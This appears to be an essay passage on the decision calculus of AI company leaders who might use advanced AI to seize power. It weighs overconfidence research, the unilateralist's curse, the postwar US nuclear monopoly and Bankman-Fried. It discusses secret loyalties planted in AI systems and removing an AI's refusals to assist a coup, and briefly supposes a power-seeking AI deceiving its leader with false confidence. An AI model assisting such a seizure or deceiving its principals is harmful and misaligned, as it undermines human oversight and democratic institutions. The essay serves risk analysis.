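The clearest exception is a leader whose company is still ahead but whose board is about to dismiss them. The leader's personal prospects have collapsed, but the company's AI is as powerful as ever, and the leader may still have privileged access to it until the dismissal takes effect.

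That opportunity may be very short. A dismissed chief executive can lose access within minutes, so an attempt would need warning and probably preparation. OpenAI's board gave Altman almost no warning in 2023, though he got his job back without seizing power. A leader with strong support from staff and investors may be able to return the same way, in which case S is well above 20 and the threshold is higher.

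Some other leaders may keep the means to seize power even as their prospects get worse. An unpopular head of state who is about to lose an election usually commands the armed forces until leaving office. If a company falls behind in research but governments still use its older AI systems, a secret loyalty in those systems could still help its leader seize power. A company that is about to lose its lead still has the strongest AI, and Powell's condition explains why its leader might act before that advantage disappears.

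Other people can make a losing leader less dangerous by offering a tolerable way out, such as leaving with money and some reputation. But this may mean treating people who have behaved badly generously, and future leaders may take more risks if they know they will be comfortable after losing.

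## How well do founders judge their chances?

A leader who values every outcome correctly can still make a bad decision by misjudging the chance of success. Suppose sole control is worth 2,000, not trying is worth 100 and failure is worth 0. An attempt then breaks even at a 5% chance of success. A leader who thinks the chance is 9% expects to gain 80 by trying, but if the true chance is 2%, the expected result is a loss of 60.

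Nobody has tested how well people judge their odds of seizing power, but researchers have asked many founders about their businesses' chances. *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success* (Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg, 1988) reports a spring 1985 survey of 2,994 Americans who had recently become business owners, mostly by starting or buying a small firm. Nearly half were retailers. They estimated the odds that their own business would succeed and the odds for any business like it.

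| | Own business | Any business like it |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 8.1 in 10 | 5.9 in 10 |
| Owners who said at least 7 in 10 | 81% | 39% |
| Owners who said 10 in 10 | 33% | 11% |

Earlier studies found that between 50% and 71% of businesses closed or changed hands within five years. The owners' confidence had almost nothing to do with their preparation. Nine factors that earlier research linked to success, including education, experience and starting capital, together explained about 1% of the variation in the odds they gave themselves. Owners who had been in business for 16 months were as optimistic as those who had just begun.

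Some of this optimism may be more reasonable than it looks. A business can change hands because its owner sold it at a profit. Most businesses can also be better than average if a few are dreadful. And the owners answered after they had committed their money. People tend to talk up choices they have already made, so the owners may have been more doubtful before they started.

That last possibility is hardly reassuring when someone prepares to seize power and plans to decide later whether to do it. Years of preparation might make the plan look better to them without making it more likely to work.

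On average, the owners put their own chances at 8.1 in 10, or odds of about 4.3 to 1, and those of similar businesses at 5.9 in 10, or about 1.4 to 1. They therefore gave themselves roughly three times the odds they gave similar businesses. Tripling the odds of something with a 2% chance raises that chance to nearly 6%. We don't know whether AI company leaders overrate their chances as much as these owners did, but if they do, that alone would take the leader in the first example past the 5% threshold.

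### Different kinds of overconfidence

Camerer and Lovallo's *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999) examined the same tendency in the laboratory. Participants decided whether to enter a market in which only the highest-ranked entrants made money. The ranking depended sometimes on chance and sometimes on skill. More people entered when it depended on skill, apparently because too many expected to outrank the others.

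But in later experiments of this kind, people crowded into contests with easy tasks and avoided those with hard ones. When a task is hard, people tend to overestimate their own performance, but overestimate other people's even more. Taking over a country is very hard, so a leader might wrongly assume that rivals or the government would handle the struggle better.

Senior executives also misjudge how much they know. *Overconfidence in Labor Markets* (2022) describes research in which the chief financial officers of American companies gave ranges for the stock market's annual return that they were 80% sure would contain the actual figure. The actual return fell inside the range only 33% of the time. This error, called overprecision, doesn't always encourage people to act, since someone who is too sure that a coup would fail is also overprecise and is less likely to try one.

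Wanting an outcome can also distort people's estimates of how likely it is. An experiment in *Optimism and Overconfidence* (2016) separated people's inflated view of their own performance from a general tendency to expect the outcomes they prefer. Both biases led people to overestimate their chance of a high payoff, and people with one bias tended to have the other. The threshold formula treats the chance of success and the value of sole control as separate numbers, but the people who most want to rule may also be the most likely to overestimate their chances.

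### Founders who expected to fail

Some well-known founders say they did not expect to succeed. Elon Musk told an audience at Stanford that when he started SpaceX and Tesla, he thought success was "maybe 10% likely" (Stanford eCorner, *Overcoming Setbacks and Saving Tesla*, 2015). He gave shareholders the same figure for Tesla the following year (Fortune, 2016). In June 2026, just before SpaceX's shares began trading, he told employees he had given the company less than a 10% chance (Ventresca, *Tesla cofounder JB Straubel's first pitch to Elon Musk failed*, 2026).

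If Musk remembers correctly, he knew these companies were long shots when he founded them and was not overconfident. He was willing to take the risk because he valued the prize highly. Showing such a person that the odds are poor would change nothing, because they already know. Both companies nearly failed in 2008, after SpaceX lost three rockets and Tesla's financing fell through. Musk put in more of his own money, and the investor Steve Jurvetson recalled that Musk was willing to go into personal debt.

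Musk recalled these odds after the companies had survived, though, and a long shot makes a better story. JB Straubel, another of Tesla's founders, told Ventresca that the early team thought the company had about an even chance of success, five times the chance Musk remembers giving it.

Musk's public schedules have also been much more optimistic than his stated odds. The New York Times examined 602 business goals with deadlines that he had announced over 15 years. NDTV reports that he met about 19% of them on time, and about 35% came late or never. The rest were too vague to check, had no public update or were not yet due. He met about a third of the goals with a clear result on time. Announcements also help to attract investors and push employees, so they may not be his honest forecasts. Still, someone can be realistic about whether a project will work and far too optimistic about how long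 it will take. Anyone whose plot depends on acting before rivals catch up has to get both estimates right.

Success can also teach founders to ignore warnings. Suppose 1,000 people each start two companies, and each company has an independent 10% chance of success. About ten people will succeed twice by luck alone. All ten will remember experts who said they would fail, and may conclude that they judge odds better than experts do. Straubel told Ventresca that entrepreneurs will have 10 or 20 people tell them that everything they are doing is a bad idea. It is reasonable to ignore those people when starting a car company, but the same habit would be dangerous in someone considering a coup.

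### When overconfidence pays

*The Evolution of Overconfidence* (Johnson and Fowler, 2009) offers an explanation for why overconfidence is so common even though it leads to so many mistakes. In its model, two individuals each decide whether to claim a resource worth r. If only one claims it, that individual gets it without a fight. If both do, they fight, each loses c, and the stronger one wins the resource. Neither can judge the other's strength exactly, and each claims the resource if they believe they are stronger.

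Overconfidence helps here by stopping people from walking away from fights they would have won, and by letting them take things that a stronger but more cautious rival didn't claim. Suppose the resource is worth 100, fighting lowers a person's payoff by 20, and the person would certainly lose a fight. If the rival stays away with probability q, the average payoff from claiming the resource is 100q − 20(1 − q). This is positive if the rival stays away more than one time in six. If fighting lowers the payoff by 200, the rival must stay away more than two times in three.

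The best level of confidence therefore depends on the ratio of r to c. In the simplest version of the model, where each individual's estimate of the rival's strength is too high or too low by a fixed amount, everyone ends up overconfident when r is more than 1.5 times c. When the errors vary in size, which is more realistic, everyone ends up overconfident above a ratio of about 0.7 and underconfident below it. Accurate self-assessment is stable only when the ratio is exactly at the threshold. Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman (2011), in *Fortune Favours the Bold*, found a similar result in simulated conflicts between states, where overconfident states came to predominate.

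Control of the future is worth far more than what is lost in most fights, but the model predicts extreme overconfidence about seizing it only if a cautious rival might leave it unclaimed. That could happen with distant galaxies, or with a lead in AI that nobody else dares to use. It is much less likely with a state, because a government already holds it and will usually defend it. The model also measures success by what a strategy gains across a population, so overconfidence can count as successful even if it ruins some of the people who try to seize power.

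In *Overconfidence is universal?* (2018), Muthukrishna, Henrich and colleagues object that Johnson and Fowler's model can explain underconfidence just as easily. The model predicts overconfidence only if prizes were large enough relative to the losses from fighting, and Johnson and Fowler had to guess that this was true for most of human history. Muthukrishna and colleagues also tested whether overconfidence is universal. Students in Japan, Hong Kong and Canada predicted how they would rank in a maths test and an empathy test by placing ten coins or tokens across ten bands, from the bottom tenth to the top. Some could keep any coins they placed in the correct band, which gave them a reason to be honest. Students were overconfident, accurate or underconfident depending on the group, the task and the incentive.

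This is good evidence that overconfidence is not a fixed part of human nature. It is less reassuring about founders, because they are not a random sample of people. Muthukrishna and colleagues point out that people who rank themselves too highly and are confident in that ranking are the most likely to start a business.

### One attempt, in secret

Johnson and Fowler also found that the best level of bias rises with uncertainty about an opponent's strength. They expect overconfidence to be especially common with new technologies, untested leaders and unfamiliar enemies, provided the prize is large enough. A seizure of power with advanced AI would involve all three.

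Very few comparable cases exist, since past coups mostly relied on soldiers. Even if twenty AI-enabled attempts had failed, nobody could be confident that the chance of success was closer to 2% than to 5%. Twenty failures in a row would happen 67% of the time if each attempt had a 2% chance of success, and 36% of the time if the chance were 5%.

A usurper also can't practise a whole takeover. SpaceX learned from three failed rockets before its fourth reached orbit, but someone who fails to take over a country is unlikely to get that many attempts. They could test parts of the plan, such as giving a secret loyalty to a small AI model, but this would make discovery more likely and reveal little about how soldiers, officials and the public would react.

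Cooper and colleagues advise founders to consult board members, accountants and lawyers, who can judge a business with more detachment. Would-be usurpers can't safely seek outside advice, because anyone who hears the plan could expose it. They will mostly tell people they expect to approve, so that approval is weak evidence that the plan is good.

Suppose an honest adviser predicts success for 80% of the plans that would work and 20% of those that would fail. A favourable prediction should raise a leader's estimate of the chance of success from 2% to about 7.5%. A flatterer who predicts success for every plan gives the leader no information, so the estimate should stay at 2%. But a leader who mistakes the flatterer for an honest adviser will raise it to about 7.5%, and will go ahead if the threshold for acting is 5%.

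### Would AI give better advice?

A leader who controlled an AI adviser could consult it without telling another person, but might become overconfident as a result. In an experiment described in *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025), nearly 300 managers and executives forecast Nvidia's share price. Some then discussed their forecasts with peers and became more cautious and more accurate. The others consulted ChatGPT and became more optimistic and overconfident, and their forecasts got worse.

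A plotter who had to keep the plan secret would lose access to the kind of advice that helped these executives and still have the kind that hurt them. But the experiment used an older AI model and a single company's shares, and whether optimism about a share price looks justified can depend on the week. A more capable AI, told to look for every way a plan could fail, might be a much better adviser than a nervous subordinate.

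But even an excellent forecaster would have little evidence about AI-enabled coups, and the leader would have no good way to check its answers. A record of accurate forecasts about elections and products wouldn't show that it could tell a 2% chance of seizing a country from a 5% chance. A leader who removed the AI's objections to helping with a coup might also remove its willingness to say that the coup would fail. A disobedient AI that wanted power for itself could gain by giving the leader false confidence.

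Accurate AI forecasts would prevent attempts by leaders who overestimate their chances, but they wouldn't always discourage an attempt. If a leader would try at any chance above 5% and the true chance were 10%, they might still hold back because they underestimated the odds. A better forecast would then persuade them to try.

### The most optimistic leader

So far, the question has been how wrong one leader is likely to be. If several leaders could each attempt a seizure, the unilateralist's curse means that the most optimistic one matters most. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that someone in a group is likely to act on a bad idea even if the members' judgements are unbiased on average. If each person has a probability s of wrongly thinking the idea is good, and their errors are independent, the probability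 that at least one of N people acts is

1 − (1 − s)^N

Suppose ten AI company leaders each have a 2% chance of successfully seizing power and would try if they thought their chance was above 5%. Estimates of small probabilities are often wrong by some multiple, so we can measure the errors in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). Assume the errors follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one unit. An error of one unit multiplies or divides the odds by about 2.7, so about two-thirds of the estimates fall between 0.7% and 5.3%.

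In log-odds, 2% is −3.89 and 5% is −2.94, so an estimate has to be 0.95 units too high to cross the line. Each leader has about a 17% chance of making an error that large. With ten leaders, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.83¹⁰ ≈ 85%

The highest of the ten estimates is typically between 8% and 9%, more than four times the true chance. Even if the other nine leaders are sensible, the tenth could make an attempt.

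| Number of leaders | Chance that at least one estimate is above 5% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17% |
| 3 | 43% |
| 5 | 61% |
| 10 | 85% |
| 20 | 98% |

If better information halved the typical error, the chance that at least one of ten leaders would estimate their odds above 5% would fall from 85% to about a quarter. Averaging the ten original estimates in log-odds would help even more, and the result would exceed 5% only about once in 700 times. But leaders could hardly share their estimates with each other when the subject is overthrowing the government.

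They might all rely on the same AI forecaster, and then their errors would no longer be independent. If they all made exactly the same error, the chance that anyone crossed the line would fall to 17%, but if one did, all ten would.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend that each person ask what they should believe if their judgement turns out to be the most favourable in the group. In this example, if every leader waited for an estimate of at least 14% before acting, the chance that anyone makes a mistaken attempt would fall from 85% back to 17%. But a leader has to recognise the situation and be humble enough to allow for it, and overconfident leaders are the least likely to do so.

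The model in the paper assumes that everyone wants what is best for all, but selfish people make errors too, as at auctions, where the winning bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth. Leaders' actual chances also differ, so a high estimate may partly reflect a real advantage. Leaders who thought a seizure was hopeless may never have prepared for one, in which case those who are able to try have already been selected for optimism.

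A person can also act alone on an exaggerated fear. In 1939, the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium atoms could produce an enormous explosion. He first decided to tell nobody, but when war broke out he shared the idea with colleagues because he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb, and this helped start Britain's atomic bomb project. According to Bostrom and colleagues, he later decided that he had overestimated the German threat. When several AI companies are watching one another, the leader who most overestimates the threat from a rival may be the first to act.

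The same effect can stop a plot as well as start one. If any one of ten accomplices can expose the plan, the most pessimistic of them may decide whether it goes ahead.

In the main example, an attempt is worth 40 to each of the ten leaders and not trying is worth 100, so all of them would be wrong to try. Yet there is an 85% chance of an attempt, so showing that a seizure would be irrational doesn't show that it is unlikely. The 85% assumes that every leader would act on the calculation. If each had an independent 90% chance of refusing whatever the odds, the chance of an attempt would fall to about 16%.

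## Do leaders decide by expected value at all?

People who could seize power may never weigh the prize against the odds. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks whether a group with a decisive strategic advantage would use it to create a single authority over the world, and gives several reasons why people might hold back.

One reason to doubt that leaders decide by expected value is that most people and governments value each extra unit of resources less than the last. Bostrom points out that a person will typically not stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, and that a state won't risk all its territory for a 10% chance of having ten times as much. But these gambles offer no average gain, since 0.5 × 2 and 0.1 × 10 both equal 1. Even someone who valued every extra unit equally would have no reason to accept them, so the examples don't show that people would refuse a gamble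 strongly in their favour.

People may also use rules other than maximising expected utility. They may settle for a good enough outcome, refuse some acts whatever the consequences, or do what their role seems to require. Uncertainty makes them more wary of acts that are irreversible, unprecedented and against accepted norms, because even successful revolutions often fail to deliver what their leaders promised.

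Members of a group that seizes power also face the risk of expulsion described earlier. In Bostrom's example, if 60 people out of 100 can take power and exclude the rest, 35 of the 60 can then exclude the other 25, so each of the original 100 has a reason to defend the existing rules. Finally, conquest may do too much damage to be worthwhile.

Bostrom thinks these reasons would restrain a superintelligent AI much less than a group of people. Someone who controlled such an AI would be somewhere in between. The AI could replace the other 99 conspirators, make the results easier to predict and reduce the damage. Bostrom imagines a country that could disarm all others at the press of a button without hurting anyone, and thinks a first strike would then be much more tempting. The person with the button would have only their own wants, principles and sense of their role to restrain them.

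### The American nuclear monopoly

Bostrom compares this with the position of the United States between 1945 and 1949, when no other country had nuclear weapons. It could have threatened to attack any country that tried to build them, or used its monopoly to bargain for a strong world government.

The United States did try a mild form of the bargain. Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, it would have given up its monopoly on atomic weapons, and an international agency would have controlled uranium mining and nuclear technology. No great power could have vetoed punishment for breaking the rules. Stalin saw that other countries could easily outvote the Soviet Union and rejected the plan.

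The mathematician John von Neumann, one of the founders of game theory, reportedly said of preventive war against the USSR, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, traces the remark to a Life magazine article about von Neumann's death, so the quotation is secondhand. According to Time's *Pax Americana*, "cocktail-party pundits" were asking the same question, and some argued that one calculated war was the quickest way to world government and therefore to peace. Their reasoning resembles that of an altruist who wants to seize power for everyone's good.

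The philosopher Bertrand Russell's position is less clear. Blitz argues that Russell wanted the West to threaten war unless the Soviet Union accepted international control of atomic energy, and that the threat was meant to prevent a war. Perkins (1994) also distinguishes this conditional position from a call to attack at once, but still counts it as a kind of support for preventive war. Nigel Lawson, later a British chancellor, heard Russell speak at Westminster School and remembered him recommending a nuclear attack before the Soviets had the bomb. The editor of Russell's letters replied that Lawson had forgotten that Russell recommended this only if Soviet aggression continued. Russell denied for years that he had supported preventive war, but in 1959 he told a BBC interviewer that it was "entirely true" (The Spectator, 1996).

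Threatening war can be worthwhile even when attacking at once is not. Suppose international control is worth 100, an arms race 50, and a war that fails to bring about international control 0. Attacking at once is better than an arms race only if it has a more than 50% chance of bringing about international control. If a war would be sure to fail, a threat that the West really means to carry out is worthwhile only if the Soviets are more than 50% likely to give in. If the war had a 40% chance of bringing about international control, the threat would be worthwhile even if the Soviets were only 17% likely to give in. So Russell's critics and defenders have argued about how likely he thought the Soviets were to give in.

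Senior officers raised the idea inside the government. In a 1948 memo, Admiral Ralph Ofstie strongly advocated a preventive war fought largely with nuclear weapons, according to *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile 2000). A few months earlier, a board that evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini had concluded that the country must be ready to strike before an enemy could do serious damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed that the president should consider such a change in policy and bracketed the relevant paragraphs for him. Others spoke up only in 1950, after the Soviets had tested a bomb. That August, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said the country should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, recommended preventive war in an interview, and the head of the Air Force removed him.

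### Could an attack have worked?

The atomic monopoly gave the United States less power than it might seem. A month after Hiroshima, the Army Air Forces asked for at least 123 atomic bombs. In early 1947, the country probably had parts for seven, and none were fully assembled.

By 1949, military planners were considering attacks on 70 Soviet cities. The Harmon Report, an official study that Gentile describes, estimated that these would destroy 30% to 40% of Soviet industry but would hardly weaken the public's will to fight, and might strengthen it. In April 1950, *NSC 68*, the National Security Council's secret review of American strategy, said that a nuclear attack would probably not make the Soviet government surrender. Soviet forces could still overrun most or all of Europe and Asia, leading to a long war that would destroy much of what the United States wanted to protect.

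The press made similar calculations. In 1950, Time's *Background For War* guessed that the Soviets had between 10 and 60 bombs, enough for terrible retaliation, and argued that Western Europe would be worth more to the Soviets than everything the United States could destroy in Russia. An American attack in 1947 would have met no nuclear retaliation, but the United States had far fewer bombs then.

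Suppose a quick victory that spared Europe was worth 100 to American leaders, a long rivalry with the Soviet Union 60, and a failed war 10. Attacking would have the higher expected value only if the chance of success exceeded (60 − 10) / (100 − 10), or about 56%. If winning would leave Western Europe in ruins and was therefore worth only 50, no chance of success would justify an attack, because even victory would be worse than the rivalry. A leader who only maximised expected value could easily have chosen not to attack, as Truman did.

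### Why Truman refused

Truman doesn't seem to have thought about the bomb mainly as a calculation. In July 1948, when the Soviets were blockading Berlin and American military leaders wanted access to atomic bombs, he told them that "this isn't a military weapon" and that it wiped out women, children and unarmed people. He said this in a secret meeting, so he wasn't trying to impress the public. Wellerstein says in *What You May Not Know About Truman* that the president worked hard after the war to keep the bombs out of the military's hands. The years from 1945 to 1950 matter most here, but Wellerstein's book gives them less space than Hiroshima or the Korean War, as Ross points out in *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein's The Most Awful Responsibility*.

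Other historians also emphasise morality. *Historical Trends on Preemption* gives several reasons why the United States did not exploit its monopoly and says the most important was probably the strong American aversion to starting wars. Another was the diplomat George Kennan's view that Stalin was much less reckless than Hitler, which made waiting seem safer. Silverstone (2007), in *Preventive War and American Democracy*, argues that politicians and citizens shared a norm against preventive war for decades. In public, Truman called such wars "weapons of dictators, not of free democratic countries", a remark quoted in the Carnegie Council's *The Ethical Limits to Preventive War*.

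*NSC 68* also gives political reasons against a surprise attack. It predicts that many people, especially in Western Europe, would doubt that the attack was just, which would make it difficult to build a satisfactory international order afterwards. It calls these considerations "no less weighty because they are imponderable" and treats them as ruling out an attack unless a Soviet one is already on its way. This is closer to a rule than to a calculation, although the document also contains plenty of military arithmetic.

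Gentile is more sceptical of the moral explanation. Truman dismissed preventive war as foolish in his memoirs, but Gentile thinks Truman was applying ideas about deterrence to the late 1940s that became common only later. Military planners at the time mostly wanted to win a war by destroying Soviet industry, and striking first suited that aim well. If Gentile is right, the government as a whole was less firmly opposed to preventive war than its president.

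### How much one case can show

Truman had moral, military and political reasons for restraint, so we can't tell from his case which of them would have been enough alone. The most revealing test would be whether a leader would refuse an easy, bloodless conquest. Truman never had that choice, but someone with vastly superior AI might.

Truman was also an elected president with limited time in office, and conquering the Soviet Union would not have made him a dictator at home. A chief executive who seized control would gain the prize personally. Norms can also weaken. The Carnegie Council notes that the United States launched a preventive war against Iraq in 2003, with large majorities in Congress and consistent public support.

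Hiroshima shows another limit of moral restraint. According to Wellerstein, Truman mostly just didn't interfere with existing plans for the bombing. He probably believed Hiroshima was a military base, and learned two days after the attack that it was a city. He didn't know that a second bomb would follow so soon. The day after Nagasaki, he ordered a halt and told his cabinet he was horrified at killing "all those kids".

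If this account is correct, Truman's principles restrained him only once he understood what was happening and realized that the decision was his. Someone whose AI systems gradually took over a government's work might never face an obvious moment when they had to decide either. Officials and staff could each assume that someone else had approved the plan.

### How executives think about risk

In *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking* (1987), James March and Zur Shapira drew on interviews and surveys of executives to study how they handle ordinary business risks. They found that managers paid little attention to estimates of how likely different outcomes were. When managers called a choice risky, they usually meant that its worst plausible result was very bad. They also thought a great deal about whether a choice would let them meet an important target.

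If executives judge a gamble by its worst outcome and ignore the probabilities, most would find a seizure of power unattractive, because the worst outcome is prison or death whether the chance of success is 5% or 30%. They wouldn't be tempted by a one-in-a-billion chance of ruling the universe. But they may also fail to notice when better security cuts the chance of success from 30% to 5%.

The managers also distinguished taking risks from gambling. They thought a gambler accepts the odds, whereas a good manager changes them through skill and effort. That belief is often useful in business, but it could lead someone planning a coup to treat discouraging odds as a problem to solve rather than a reason to stop.

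Chief executives are also much more optimistic and tolerant of risk than the general public, according to psychological tests that John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Manju Puri gave to senior executives for *Managerial Attitudes and Corporate Actions* (2013). They measured risk tolerance with imaginary choices between a secure income and an even chance of a much larger or smaller one.

In a standard question of this kind, a new job has an even chance of doubling a person's income for life or cutting it by a third. Most people refuse the job, but someone with logarithmic utility would accept it unless the possible cut were more than half. Yet in the earlier example, a leader with logarithmic utility and a lawful 1% share of the future needed an 83% chance of success to justify seizing power. An executive can therefore be more willing to take risks than most people and still be far too cautious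 to risk a great fortune for control of the long-term future.

### Good enough, and what someone like me does

The economist Herbert Simon used the word "satisficing" for looking for an option that meets one's needs and stopping once one is found. A satisficing leader who wanted a successful company and a comfortable life, and already had both, would have no reason to examine the odds of a coup. A larger prize wouldn't tempt them, because they don't compare options once their needs are met.

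This restraint lasts only while the leader's needs are met, and those needs can grow with success. March and Shapira found that managers below a target tended to take more risks to reach it. If a founder's idea of "good enough" was to be first to build transformative AI, a rival's breakthrough could make a previously contented founder desperate.

March and the political scientist Johan Olsen described a different way of deciding, which they called the logic of appropriateness. People ask what kind of situation they are in, what kind of person they are, and what such a person does in that situation. A judge doesn't normally calculate the expected value of taking a bribe, and a general lawfully ordered to retire normally retires. Truman's remark about the weapons of dictators follows this logic, since he objected that free countries don't start such wars.

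A role can encourage a seizure of power as well as prevent one. A head of state may believe that presidents take emergency powers in a crisis, and a founder may believe that founders keep control of what they build. No AI company has yet been able to overthrow a government, so the leader of the first one that could would have to borrow a role from elsewhere. A leader who identified as the head of a business would presumably hand the problem to the authorities, but one who identified as humanity's protector might not.

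### The man who would keep playing

Sam Bankman-Fried is the best-known example of a business leader who said he would follow expected value wherever it led. In a 2022 interview, the economist Tyler Cowen asked whether he would play a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying the one we have, and whether he would keep playing, double or nothing. Bankman-Fried accepted, on the assumption that the new Earth would really add as much value as the first. When Cowen suggested that repeated play would lead to nonexistence, he replied that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

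The table shows what happens if he keeps playing.

| Rounds | Chance that anything is left | Average number of Earths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 1.02 |
| 10 | 1 in 840 | 1.22 |
| 20 | 1 in 700,000 | 1.49 |
| 100 | About 1 in 2 × 10²⁹ | 7.2 |

The expected number of Earths rises by 2% with each round, so someone whose utility is proportional to that number always prefers to play again. But this average comes from a shrinking chance of having a growing number of Earths, and anyone who never stops will lose everything with probability 1.

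Playing forever is the worst plan even by Bankman-Fried's own standard, because stopping after any number of rounds has a higher expected value. But at each round, playing once more has a higher expected value than stopping. The game therefore has no best stopping point, and a person who follows expected value one round at a time will play forever.

Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in November 2022. Billions of dollars of its customers' money had gone to Alameda Research, a trading firm he also owned. A jury convicted him of fraud and conspiracy a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Caroline Ellison, who had run Alameda, testified that he had said he would be happy to flip a coin that might destroy the world, as long as winning the flip made the world more than twice as good. The judge quoted this at the sentencing and concluded that Bankman-Fried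 had made a very bad bet about the likelihood of getting caught.

The philosophy may not have caused the fraud, since people who have never heard of expected utility also hide losses with other people's money, as Nick Leeson did at Barings. Ellison was cooperating with prosecutors, which gave her a reason to help their case. Bankman-Fried denied that he had meant to steal. Shortly after the collapse, he told the journalist Kelsey Piper that a lot of his talk about ethics had been a front, so he may have cared less about maximising the good than he claimed.

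Bankman-Fried's career is stronger evidence about the people around him. He said publicly that he would gamble the Earth over and over, and experienced investors, politicians and charities went on trusting him for months. A company's ordinary checks may therefore fail to keep such a person from power, even one who has described their attitude to risk in advance.

### Which do AI leaders resemble?

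Like Bankman-Fried, Elon Musk has made risky bets, putting much of his own fortune into companies that he remembers giving about a 10% chance of success. But the losses would have fallen mainly on him and his investors, and someone willing to gamble money they could earn again may not be willing to gamble their freedom or the world. Musk's remarks about AI at the launch of an xAI model in July 2025 sound more like curiosity than expected-value reasoning. He said he had somewhat reconciled himself to the possibility that AI would turn out badly, because he would at least like to be alive to see it.

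Other leaders have openly accepted large risks. In May 2023, Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. All three kept building more powerful systems. In September 2025, Amodei estimated a 25% chance that things would go really badly.

This would resemble Cowen's game if the world would be safe without their companies. But suppose a leader thinks the chance of disaster is 25% if their company stays in the race and 30% if it leaves the field to less careful rivals. That leader could stay in order to reduce the risk and still consistently refuse Cowen's game, because refusing it would keep the Earth safe. The weakest part of this reasoning is the 30% estimate, which nobody can check and which the leader has a strong personal interest in believing.

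The head of an AI company could just as well stay in the race out of habit, or because building AI is the job, as from an expected-value calculation. A rival's newest model is an obvious target to beat, much like the targets that March and Shapira's managers focused on. When OpenAI's founders told Musk in 2018 that they would not risk destroying the world to win a close race, they were reasoning from the worst case, as those managers did.

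Decisions about how fast to build AI are therefore weak evidence about how someone would treat a chance to seize power. An aspiring dictator would be reluctant to give up part of a lead by delaying a model for safety, but might do so to get AI that is more likely to obey. A leader who presses on may want to rule, or may just fear losing customers.

An AI adviser could also calculate the expected value for executives who would never do it themselves. Most would presumably still refuse to act on the result, but a leader who already followed the AI's recommendations in every other decision might find it harder to ignore this one.
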